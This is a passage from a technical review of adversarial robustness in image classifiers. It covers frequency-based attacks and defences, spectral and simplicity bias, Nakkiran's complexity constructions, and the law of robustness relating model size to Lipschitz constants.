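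JPEG's rounding makes it harder to attack by gradient. A tiny change in a wave's strength usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and plain PGD has no direction to follow. The attack's failure can then be mistaken for robustness. The standard remedy, the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real compression to compute the prediction but replaces its derivative with that of a smooth function, often one that leaves the image unchanged. Xie and colleagues used BPDA to test their own defence, which has a switching step that blocks gradients in the same way. Against a defence that resizes or crops images at random, an attacker can average the gradient over many random versions, a technique called expectation over transformations.

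An attacker may only need to guess that a defence removes fine detail, without knowing exactly how it works. Sharma and colleagues took the image-processing steps from the four best defences in a 2017 competition and put them in front of the adversarially trained network. The defences used a trained denoiser; random resizing and padding; shearing, shifting, zooming and rotation; and smoothing with a median filter. The researchers targeted their attacks at the network without these steps. Low-frequency attacks succeeded much more often than unrestricted ones, and the winning denoiser gave no extra protection against them.

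*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea with a generative model. The researchers encoded each image with part of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then altered the resulting code instead of the pixels and decoded it. The decoder tends to turn small changes in the code into smooth, mostly low-frequency changes in the picture. Attacks computed on a ResNet-50 fooled nine ImageNet networks 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best of seven other methods. On the four transformers among the nine, the figures were 86.5% and 72.8%. Against defences that try to clean the image first, the improvement was as large as 34.3 points.

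The low-frequency changes can't fully explain the attack's success. Shaar and colleagues also averaged over random resizing and cropping, which alone should help an attack survive image processing, and they penalized changes beyond 16/255 instead of forbidding them. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an effective attack must consist of fine detail.

### Networks trained without fine detail

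A filter in front of an existing network might fail because the network learned to depend on the frequencies the filter removes. A fairer test is to train a new network on filtered images. Zhang and colleagues did this on ImageNet with MobileNet, a small convolutional network. They then attacked the trained network in the frequency band it had learned from and compared it with a standard network under the same attack.

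| Frequencies in the training images and the attack | Trained on filtered images, no attack | Trained on filtered images, attacked | Standard network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–65 cycles | 72.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 0–25 cycles | 66.5% | 0.2% | 5.0% |
| 0–15 cycles | 58.6% | 0.3% | 17.5% |
| 0–10 cycles | 52.0% | 0.5% | 31.1% |
| 0–5 cycles | 34.9% | 0.7% | 50.6% |

Networks trained without fine detail were easier to fool with low-frequency attacks, and much easier when the band was narrow. This is probably because a standard network can also use information outside the attacked band, whereas a network trained on 0–5 cycles has none to use. The network trained on 0–5 cycles must separate a thousand classes using small differences in a few coarse patterns, which are easy to reverse at any frequency.

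Training on filtered images did not make the networks ignore fine detail either. The network trained on 0–65 cycles had an accuracy of 1.7% when F-PGD targeted only higher frequencies, which were absent from its training images. Training had neither rewarded the network for using those frequencies nor penalized it for responding to them. A filter in front of the network would remove this second weakness but not the first.

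Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, used a penalty instead of removing information. Their networks saw ordinary images, but the training loss also contained the terms

λ₁ · ‖f(x) − f(x_low)‖² + λ₂ · ‖f(x) − f(x_high)‖²,

where f(x) is the vector of class scores, and x_low and x_high are filtered copies of the image. The first term pushes the network to give the same scores with and without fine detail. The second pushes it to give the same scores with and without coarse patterns. Setting λ₂ to zero gives a network that should rely on low frequencies.

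They trained such networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class selection from ImageNet, then attacked them with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, close to 8/255. The table gives the best robust accuracy they found across all filter settings.

| Dataset | Low-frequency term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Ten-class ImageNet | 0% | 36% |

The same low-frequency constraint gave a robust accuracy of 41% on SVHN and no robustness on the other two datasets. On SVHN, the best result came from matching scores on copies of the images that kept a 12×12 square of low-frequency components, while a 20×20 square gave no robustness.

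The constraint helped more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, which suggests that sensitivity to fine detail is not the main problem. Heat maps showed that ordinary SVHN networks were already insensitive to the highest frequencies, while ordinary CIFAR-10 networks responded to both low and high ones. Bernhard and colleagues attributed this difference in sensitivity to the data, since nearly all the useful information in SVHN's house numbers is coarse. That fits other evidence that the frequencies attacks exploit depend on the dataset. However, the researchers also used a different architecture for each dataset, so the images may not account for the whole difference.

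The penalty may have left the CIFAR-10 networks free to keep using fine detail, so Bernhard and colleagues also applied it while training on low-pass filtered CIFAR-10 images. The best robust accuracy was 11%, up from zero but far below what one would expect if the strong claim were true. In a separate test, they trained a CIFAR-10 network only on low-pass filtered images, so that it could not learn to use fine detail. Attacks on this network were concentrated at low frequencies, which correspond to coarse patterns, while attacks on an ordinary network were spread almost evenly across the spectrum.

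The penalties were unexpectedly helpful when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone gave 84% accuracy on clean images and 55% under attack. Adding only the high-frequency term, which had been useless by itself, raised accuracy under attack to as much as 60% without lowering clean accuracy. Bernhard and colleagues suggested that adversarial training already pushes networks towards low frequencies, so a penalty that pushes the other way may complement it. On SVHN, adding both terms raised accuracy under attack from 54% to 66% and lowered clean accuracy by only one point. These gains suggest that relying on high-frequency information is not always harmful.

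### Networks guided by brain recordings

Robust networks often rely more on low frequencies, but this reliance may either cause their robustness or merely accompany it. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) distinguishes between these possibilities using networks whose robustness comes from recordings of human brain activity.

Neural guidance trains a network to classify images and also to make its second-to-last layer resemble the brain's responses to pictures. The researchers compared seven such networks with an unguided baseline and three controls, one guided by random noise and two by real brain responses to the wrong images. Each of the seven had learned from a different region of the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that people use to recognize objects. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on 50 ImageNet classes. They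 measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

Guidance from later brain regions made networks more robust, and the noise and mismatched controls did not reproduce the benefit. The researchers then measured each frequency band's share of the energy in successful PGD perturbations, and used that share as a measure of how much the network relied on the band. They compared the change in each band's share with the gain in robustness across the seven guided networks and three controls.

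| Cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

The 28–56 band mattered because an earlier study had found that people depend on a band about one octave wide to recognize objects, which it named the human channel. The correlation of 0.98 does not establish that reliance on this band makes networks robust, because it comes from only ten networks, and guidance had changed much else about them besides their spectra.

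To test the cause directly, the researchers trained new networks without any brain data. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions that were informative only in a chosen frequency band. Outside that band, they kept the strength of every wave but randomized its position, which destroys shapes and edges. One condition preserved the human channel, and another preserved frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Two more preserved a broader low-frequency range based on Gaussian blur, and a fifth combined the human-channel images with the lowest-frequency images. The researchers trained five networks per condition, each with different random starting weights, and never altered the test images.

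Training shifted the perturbation spectra towards the intended bands but brought little or no gain in robustness. Networks biased towards the human channel were less robust than the baseline, and a stronger bias made them worse. The combined condition was also less robust than the baseline, although its spectrum was the most similar to that of the guided networks. The low-frequency conditions brought at most modest gains, and according to the methods section, all the biased networks were comparable to the baseline or below it. Yet the spectra of the low-frequency networks had shifted much further than those of the guided networks. If relying on low frequencies were the main source of robustness, the low-frequency networks should have gained at least as much as the guided ones.

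The researchers also ran the reverse test, scrambling one band and leaving the rest intact. Scrambling the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. Coarse information therefore seems useful for robustness, even though relying on it more adds little.

Some details of the design slightly weaken these conclusions. Images that keep only the lowest frequencies are hardly recognizable, so a network that trains on many of them may learn less, which would lower its accuracy with or without an attack. The stated settings also centre the human-channel filter at 2^4.5, or about 23 cycles, below the 28–56 band. This may be an error in the description, because the paper reports that reliance did rise in the intended band. The discrepancy affects the conclusion about the human channel more than the one about low frequencies.

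The researchers measured how differently each network represented every pair among 1,000 images, then compared the pattern with the same measurements from recordings of three brain regions. Most of the biased networks were no closer to the brain than the baseline, whereas the guided networks were clearly closer in the early and middle visual regions. The paper concludes that a shift in frequency is probably a side effect of learning more human-like representations. The comparison suggests that a bias can make a network use a certain frequency band without making it extract the same information from that band as people do.

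### Consequences for the three forms of the claim

These tests are little evidence against the weaker claim that networks are more sensitive to fine detail than people are. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a network trained only on the 105–120 cycle band reached 52.8% accuracy on ImageNet, and nobody would expect a person to identify a photograph from that band. The success of low-frequency attacks doesn't contradict this, because a network can be unusually sensitive to fine detail and also vulnerable to low-frequency changes.

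The strong form fails as a general explanation. Attacks can exploit fine detail, but removing it mostly shifts them to other frequencies. The extended form, which concerns capacity and compression, needs its own experiments, and these have to include attacks at every frequency. If a smaller or compressed network responds less to fine detail, that alone is no reason to think it is safer.

Defenders of the frequency account can reasonably reply that low-frequency attacks are often visible. Sharma and colleagues found that people could see their low-frequency perturbations at 16/255, though they could still recognize the pictures. Changes of equal size can differ greatly in visibility. If adversarial examples must be invisible, low-frequency attacks should have a smaller budget, and fine detail might again account for most of the attacks that succeed. Sharma and colleagues even suggested that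 relying on low frequencies could protect a network from invisible attacks without adversarial training.

This reply defends a narrower claim than the original one. Zhang and colleagues report that F-PGD-L can produce imperceptible adversarial examples, though the changes are easier to see at lower frequencies, so invisible attacks are probably not limited to fine detail. If they do favour fine detail, this is partly because human eyesight determines where an attacker can hide a change. Separating this effect from the network's own sensitivity would require dividing the smallest successful perturbation in each band by the smallest change a person can see there. None of these studies measured this.

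## The preference for simple functions and its effect on robustness

Fine patterns easily fool neural networks, even though networks fit low-frequency functions first during training. These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of frequency. Fine patterns have high spatial frequency, meaning that pixel values change rapidly across the image, while a low-frequency function is one whose output changes slowly as its input changes. This preference for simple functions may still affect robustness, and some theory and experiments suggest that it makes networks easier to fool.

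### Spectral bias

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network on a target whose frequencies they controlled. The input was a single number z between 0 and 1, and the target was a sum of ten sine waves:

λ(z) = Σᵢ Aᵢ · sin(2πkᵢz + φᵢ).

The frequencies kᵢ ran from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, and the phases φᵢ were random. The network had six layers of 256 units and learned from 200 evenly spaced points. Every 100 steps, the researchers took the Fourier transform of its output to see how much of each wave it had learned. The network learned the slower waves first, even when the amplitudes Aᵢ rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so that fitting the fast waves would have reduced the error most.

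In a second test, they shifted a trained network's weights in random directions. The high-frequency parts of the output deteriorated much sooner than the low-frequency parts, which suggests that fast oscillation needs finely tuned weights. Steepness may also explain why networks learn low frequencies first. A sine wave of amplitude 1 and frequency 50 has a maximum slope of about 314, compared with 31 at frequency 5. The size of the weights limits how steep a network's output can be, and gradient descent increases the weights only gradually.

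Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, gave a more exact account for very wide two-layer networks. The weights of such a network barely move from their random starting values, so it trains almost like a linear model. The neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs, describes how much a training step that changes the output for one input also changes it for the other. This kernel has eigenfunctions, which are components of the target that the network learns almost independently. Each has an eigenvalue λ that sets its learning rate. After T steps, the share of a component's error that remains is roughly

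(1 − λ)^T.

With λ = 0.1, about 0.5% of the error remains after 50 steps. With λ = 0.001, about 95% remains. Cao and colleagues proved a bound of this form for the components with the largest eigenvalues. The bound holds for any target function if the network is wide enough and has enough training data.

When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sine waves. Harmonics that oscillate faster have smaller eigenvalues, so the network learns them later. In an experiment with harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4, a network with 4,096 hidden units learned them in that order, even when the higher degrees had larger amplitudes. The order was the same for several uneven input distributions, which the sphere calculation doesn't cover. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that their theory shares the known limitations of the wide-network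 approach, and practical networks often move far from their starting weights.

The order of learning also depends on where the data lie. Rahaman and colleagues placed their one-dimensional inputs on a curve in the plane, at a distance from the centre of

R(z) = 1 + ½ · sin(2πLz).

The curve is a circle when L = 0 and a flower with L petals otherwise. The target was again a sum of waves along the curve, now with frequencies up to 200. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the high frequencies. This is because a function that varies slowly across the plane can oscillate quickly along a winding curve. For example, distance from the centre is a simple function of position, but it rises and falls 20 times along a flower with 20 petals.

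In a classification version of this task, two networks that differed only in their random starting weights labelled the points on a 20-petal flower-shaped curve almost perfectly, but their outputs differed considerably away from the curve. This suggests that an attack could succeed by moving an input off the curve, where the training data do not determine the output, though Rahaman and colleagues did not attack these networks.

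### Why spectral bias allows sensitivity to fine detail

The checkerboard score from the first section responds only to fine detail, but it never oscillates, so spectral bias does not keep a network from learning it.

A network may still learn fine detail slowly, because fine detail is faint. When gradient descent trains a linear model with squared error, each pattern's eigenvalue, which sets how fast the model learns it, is proportional to the pattern's variance in the training images. Under the inverse-square rule for natural images, the model learns a pattern ten times finer at about a hundredth of the rate. This fits the finding by Wang, Wu and colleagues that networks learn coarse patterns early and fine ones later. Given enough training, even a slowly learned pattern can become a large part of what the network uses.

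### Function frequency in image classifiers

Nobody can sample a function of thousands of pixel values densely enough to compute its full Fourier transform, so *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) uses two indirect measurements.

The first added a wave to the training labels. For each CIFAR-10 image X, they took a share S(X) of the probability assigned to the correct class and spread it equally over all ten classes. This share was

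S(X) = α · (1 + sin(2πf · (‖X‖ − m))),

where ‖X‖ is the ℓ2 length of the image's list of pixel values, m is the average length in the dataset, and α sets the strength of the noise. A network that fits the altered labels must have learned a function that oscillates at frequency f. Networks fitted slow waves almost immediately, but did not learn sufficiently fast ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more readily.

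They also made the label noise oscillate along a single wave pattern in the image, which connects the two kinds of frequency. A network fitted this noise most easily when the pattern had a low, but not zero, spatial frequency. They suggested that this could come from the training data, in which low frequencies are stronger and more common, or from convolution, but they did not separate these causes.

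The second measurement blended one test image into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and took the Fourier transform of the network's class probabilities along this path. On CIFAR-10, training raised the function frequency on paths between different classes but lowered it on paths within a class. More accurate networks had a larger gap between these frequencies, whether the improvement came from a better architecture, more data or longer training. The gap also grew during training on ImageNet, though the frequency within classes sometimes rose as well. Spectral bias is therefore more complicated in real classifiers than a steady rise from low frequencies to high ones.

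A network can be smooth along a path between two images and still be fooled by a small change in another direction, because the path follows only one direction among thousands. Finding that a function is smooth within each class and changes sharply between classes along such paths therefore doesn't show that it is robust. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues left the measurement of robust models to future work.

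Kammonen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Spectral Bias and Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, tried to compare the two properties by training the same networks in two ways. One method was stochastic gradient descent, the usual approach. The other, adaptive random Fourier features, samples the frequencies of the hidden units to suit the target. They defined spectral bias as

(E_high − E_low) / (E_high + E_low),

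where E_high and E_low are the errors in the upper and lower parts of the spectrum, divided so that each part has half the target's variance. A value of 0 means that the network fits both parts equally well. On a one-dimensional function with a steep jump, gradient descent gave a value close to 1 and the sampling method a value near 0.

The researchers then used both methods to train MNIST classifiers to the same accuracy. Random noise on 50 pixels harmed the networks trained by gradient descent more, while noise on all 784 pixels harmed the networks trained by the other method more. The second result reversed when the researchers used noisy validation images to decide when to stop training. They called the noise an adversarial attack, but they did not search for a harmful direction, so these mixed results are weak evidence about adversarial robustness. Kammonen and colleagues also reported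 spectral bias only for the one-dimensional task.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label and ignore others. It can prevent the network from learning some useful features at all, whereas spectral bias concerns the order in which a network learns. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using only that feature. If one class has positive values and the other has negative values, a single threshold is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

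One of their datasets had one simple feature and 49 complex features that alternated in five bands. Each feature predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some features' values among the test examples, which removed any connection with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect on its predictions. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. They could still learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple feature was missing.

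The researchers found the same behaviour with images that placed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 picture. One class combined a zero with a car, and the other combined a one with a truck. Four standard architectures used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the CIFAR-10 pictures alone.

Ignoring useful features can make a network easier to fool. As a simplified example, suppose 50 features each equal +1 in one class and −1 in the other. An attacker can flip the prediction of a classifier that uses only one feature by making an ℓ2 change just over 1. Flipping the prediction of a classifier that averages all 50 requires a change of about 7.1, the square root of 50. Shah and colleagues computed universal perturbations for their networks and found that over 99% of the ℓ2 budget went to the simplest feature. Different kinds of network had almost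 the same universal perturbation, which may help explain why attacks transfer between networks.

The extra protection in this example depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all 50 features at once, so a change just over 1 per feature defeats both classifiers.

Simplicity bias also reduced accuracy on ordinary test data. When the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and the complex features predicted the label perfectly, fully connected networks relied on the simple feature and reached about 95%. Adversarial training made networks somewhat more robust by leading them to combine several simple features, but they still did not use the complex ones.

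These datasets separate simple and complex features far more cleanly than photographs do. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noted that earlier work used partly artificial data because a feature had no general definition. They gave a rigorous definition and showed that the bias exists in networks with one hidden layer. Their result does not establish how extreme the bias is in deep networks trained on natural images.

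A faint checkerboard is as simple as average brightness by the measure Shah and colleagues used, because a classifier needs only one threshold to use either. A preference for simple features therefore doesn't keep a network from relying on fragile fine detail.

### Nakkiran's constructions

Simplicity could also limit robustness regardless of how the network is trained. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) considers three reasons why robust classifiers might be hard to obtain: they may need more training data, take more computation to learn, or need to be more complex. The paper constructs artificial tasks in which robust classifiers provably need to be more complex.

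In the first task, the label y is +1 or −1. Each of n pixels xᵢ independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The simple classifiers are linear and predict the sign of Σ wᵢxᵢ for some weights wᵢ. The images are 200×200, so n = 40,000, and the ℓ∞ budget is ε = 0.5.

Adding up all the pixels gives a simple, accurate classifier. The sum multiplied by y has an average of 0.02 × 40,000 = 800 and a standard deviation of about 200. The classifier makes a mistake only when this product falls four standard deviations below its average, which happens for about 3 images in 100,000. Random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 on every pixel mostly cancels out, so it raises the standard deviation to only about 208 and the error rate to about 6 in 100,000.

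An attacker can instead change every pixel by 0.5 toward the wrong class. These changes add up to 20,000, or 25 times the average value of the sum, so the classifier fails on almost every image.

No other choice of weights avoids the problem. Write zᵢ = y · xᵢ, which is +1 when a pixel agrees with the label and −1 when it does not. The worst attack lowers the score for the correct class by ε · Σ|wᵢ|, so the classifier withstands it only if

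Σ wᵢzᵢ > ε · Σ|wᵢ|.

The average of the left side is at most 0.02 · Σ|wᵢ|. To withstand the attack, the sum must therefore exceed its average by more than (ε − 0.02) · Σ|wᵢ|. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its average, shows that the probability of this is at most

exp(−(ε − 0.02)² · (Σ|wᵢ|)² / (2 · Σwᵢ²)).

Nakkiran's proof mistakenly has 0.01 where this one has 0.02, but the argument still holds for ε above 0.02. Since (Σ|wᵢ|)² is never smaller than Σwᵢ², no linear classifier can have a robust accuracy above about 89% at ε = 0.5. The bound is much lower for classifiers that use many pixels. If a classifier gives equal weight to 40 pixels and ignores the rest, its robust accuracy is below 1%.

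A linear classifier can reduce the damage by using fewer pixels, but then it is barely better than guessing, as these calculated values show.

| Pixels used, with equal weights | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 13% |
| 101 | 58% | almost 0% |
| 40,000 | 99.997% | almost 0% |

A slightly more complex classifier solves the task by rounding each pixel to −1 or +1 before adding them up. A change of 0.5 can't move a pixel past zero, so rounding undoes the attack completely, and the error rate stays at about 3 in 100,000. A network can get the same effect with two rectifier units per pixel:

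max(0, x + 0.5) − max(0, x − 0.5) − 0.5.

This equals 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.5, and −0.5 whenever x is at most −0.5. The resulting score is flat within the attacker's budget around every image in the task and changes only in the gaps between the permitted pixel values, whereas the linear score has the same slope everywhere. A robust function can therefore be more complex overall but less steep where the data lie, so the need for complexity is consistent with the idea that smoothness near the data protects a network.

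In Nakkiran's second task, a robust classifier must be far more complex than an accurate one. The input contains a string z of n bits, and the label is g(z), where g is so irregular that predicting it noticeably better than guessing takes exponential time. An extra coordinate, equal to ε · g(z), reveals the label. A classifier that reads this coordinate is always right on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker who can change the coordinate by ε can set it to zero. A robust classifier therefore has to recover z and compute g, which takes exponential time. The full version spreads the signal over many coordinates, so that a simple classifier also withstands random noise.

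These constructions prove that a task can have an accurate simple classifier and a robust complex one, but no classifier that is both simple and robust. They also show that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can come from the choice of classifiers. In the earlier checkerboard example, the trade-off came from the data instead, because the attack could erase the faint signal and no classifier could recover it.

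The constructions don't establish which situation applies to natural images. Nakkiran assumed that robust image classifiers exist because people seem to classify images robustly. But pixels in photographs are not independent and take many closely spaced values, so rounding cannot simply undo a small change. Deep networks are also much more complex than linear classifiers, and the first task gives no evidence that deep networks are still too simple.

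### Evidence from image models

The usual preference for simplicity seems to work well on standard image classification. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) searched for the best activation functions for different tasks. On image tasks, the best ones were nearly identical to those in common use, while functions that favoured more complex solutions did better on some other tasks, such as those with tabular data. If robustness requires a weaker preference for simplicity, making a network robust may therefore reduce its accuracy on clean images.

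In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) examined this trade-off in CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. They changed the models' simplicity bias by smoothing the activation function in convolutional networks and by rescaling the normalization layers in a transformer. They then trained the models further on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with perturbations of at most 0.03 in ℓ∞ norm. To measure simplicity bias, they divided each model's sensitivity to low spatial frequencies by its sensitivity to high ones.

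| CLIP model | Low-to-high sensitivity ratio | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard activation | 1.59 | 96.0% | 41.2% |
| ResNet-50, smoother activation | 2.39 | 96.7% | 26.6% |
| Transformer, normalization scaled by 1.5 | 2.64 | 97.7% | 32.5% |
| Transformer, normalization scaled by 0.9 | 3.31 | 98.0% | 17.3% |

Within each architecture, the model that was relatively less sensitive to fine detail was slightly more accurate on clean images but easier to fool. The researchers concluded that more complex models better withstand gradient-based attacks.

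However, the sensitivity ratio does not necessarily measure simplicity, because it depends on spatial frequency. For example, the oscillating brightness score would have an extremely high ratio, although it is not a simple function.

The attacks also look unreliable. A single step of FGSM reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 53.9%, but an attack that repeats such steps reduced it only to 88.3%. Repeated steps should normally do more damage, so the true robust accuracies may be much lower, and stronger attacks could change the ranking of the models. The results of Chang and colleagues are therefore only weak evidence that simplicity itself makes image models vulnerable, but they do not support the idea that lower sensitivity to fine detail makes a model robust.

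## Model size and robustness

Nakkiran's constructions do not show how complex a robust classifier of real images has to be. Researchers have studied this question through model size, usually measured by width or number of parameters. Theory gives a minimum size for networks that fit their training data smoothly. In experiments, larger networks have usually gained more from adversarial training, but size alone has not made a network robust.

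### The capacity needed to fit data robustly

Suppose a training set contains n images with d pixel values each and two possible labels. A network fits the set if it labels every image correctly, and fits it robustly if it also gives the same label to every point within an ℓ2 distance δ of each image. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) compares the capacity that the two tasks require. It measures capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way.

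Some networks with a VC dimension of order n log n can fit any n points. Gao and colleagues proved that a function class that can robustly fit any n images more than 2δ apart, with any labels, needs a VC dimension of at least order nd, where d is the number of pixel values per image. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10's, with 50,000 images of 3,072 pixel values each, n log n is about 540,000 and nd is about 154 million, ignoring constants.

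The factor d already appears with two training images. Around any point in image space, one can place d test points, each a short step away along a different pixel axis, and label them arbitrarily. If the steps are shorter than 2δ/√d, one can then place two training images with opposite labels on either side of the central point, just over 2δ apart, so that each test point lies within δ of the image that shares its label. A function that fits the two images robustly must label all d test points as chosen. With n images arranged in widely separated pairs, the class can label about nd/2 points in every possible way.

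For a network of fixed depth, the VC dimension grows only slightly faster than the number of parameters, so the number of parameters must also grow almost in proportion to nd. But this is a worst-case bound. A network for CIFAR-10 only has to fit one particular set of labelled pictures, in which similar pictures often share a label, rather than every possible relabelling.

### The law of robustness

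Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a related result for typical datasets, and theirs covers models of every size. The model f has a single output and learns by squared error. The labels contain some noise, so even the best possible prediction from an image has an average squared error of σ². If f has a training error below σ² by a margin η, it must have memorized part of the noise. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

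Lip(f) ≥ c · (η/σ) · √(nd/p),

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm, p is the number of parameters and c is a constant.

The result assumes that the model's parameters are not enormous and that a small change in them changes the output only slightly. It also assumes that the images are drawn independently from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L is close to its average on nearly all the data. The probability that it differs from its average by t or more is at most 2 · exp(−dt²/(2KL²)), where d is the dimension of the data and K is a constant. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions satisfy isoperimetry, and so do uniform distributions on spheres and cubes.

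The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random and equal to +1 or −1. Fix one function before drawing the data. Because it stays close to its average, it can't be near +1 on a good share of the images and near −1 on another good share. One of the two sets has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²), so the chance that the function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The chance that any of them fits the labels is therefore at most about

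exp(p − nd/L²),

which is tiny unless L is at least of order √(nd/p).

For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the term √(nd/p) has these values.

| Parameters, p | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1.5 million | 10 |
| 15 million | 3.2 |
| 150 million | 1.0 |

A model with as many parameters as training images may be able to fit the labels, but its output has to change sharply in response to small changes in the input. Fitting the labels with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the input dimension.

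These values are in units where a typical image has a length of about 1. If the score is 1 and the Lipschitz constant is 10, no change shorter than 0.1 can bring the score to zero. In the same units, changing every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change with a length of very roughly 0.1. Because the law leaves out constants, it can't be used to determine whether a network with 1.5 million parameters could withstand changes of that size.

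### Why a large model can still be steep

The law sets a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and a model's actual constant can be far above it. If a steep network with 1.5 million parameters is given 148.5 million more that training leaves at zero, the lower bound falls from about 10 to about 1, but the network computes the same function and is just as easy to attack.

Bubeck and Sellke showed that smooth models of about the minimum size exist. Their construction places a smooth bump at each training image, whose height equals the image's label. It needs n(d + 1) parameters, enough to store every image and label, and has a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n or d. For smaller models, a similar construction first projects the images onto p/n dimensions, and its Lipschitz constant is of order √(nd/p). The bound is therefore close to the best possible. But a model that stores its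 training set and returns zero almost everywhere else is useless for new images, and the proof gives no evidence that gradient descent finds a smooth solution when one exists.

A small model can also avoid the bound by not memorizing noise. Bubeck and Sellke noted that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level would achieve this, and that experiments had already found early stopping helpful. Training a small network to imitate a large one does not avoid the bound, because it improves the small network's bound by at most a logarithmic factor in the large network's size.

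Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about the data and proved a bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded space. This is weaker by a factor of √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. With 1.5 million parameters, √(n/p) is 0.18. They also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) for every function that fits the noisy data, however many parameters it has. This is about 1.004 at d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, so it hardly constrains the function. It would be about 3 if the images effectively varied in only ten dimensions.

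Smoothness on the training data doesn't guarantee robustness on new images either. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem", which More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up. They started from a simple inequality. If a model has training error R and Lipschitz constant L, an attack of ℓ2 length ρ can raise its training error to at most

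(√R + Lρ)².

The model's error on new images can't fall below σ², with or without an attack. If σ² = 0.04, R = 0, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the attacked training error is at most 0.01, while the error on new images is at least 0.04. A smooth model that has memorized noisy labels therefore looks more robust on its training images than on new ones. But this gap comes from label noise, so it tells us little about how much an attack increases the error.

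### Adversarial examples in random networks

Large width does not by itself make an untrained network robust, as Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. They studied networks with ReLU activations, a fixed number of layers and independent Gaussian weights. For any given input, with high probability, a step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output, and the ratio of the step's length to the input's length is at most of order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. The result holds for a wide range of widths.

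The size of the step can be explained with a linear score w · x, where x is an image with d pixel values and the weights w point in a random direction. A random direction is nearly at right angles to any given image, so the score is typically only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Moving the image along w changes the score by ‖w‖ per unit of length, so a move of about ‖x‖/√d reverses the sign. This distance is 1.8% of the image's length for CIFAR-10 and 0.26% for a 224-pixel colour photograph. Bartlett and colleagues proved that random networks are almost linear over a large enough region around the image for the same argument to work, although the constants get worse with depth.

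Attacks on these networks succeed because the output is small compared with the slope, not because the slope is unusually large. A similar argument about the law of robustness is that a large Lipschitz constant does not explain why adversarial examples are so common and easy to find. The Lipschitz constant is the function's steepest slope anywhere, whereas an attack depends on how the function behaves near one image.

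When the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network has a fair chance of computing a nearly constant function. This can remove the adversarial examples, but the network isn't useful because it gives almost every image the same score. Whether trained networks remain as close to linear as random ones is an open question.

### Early experiments with width

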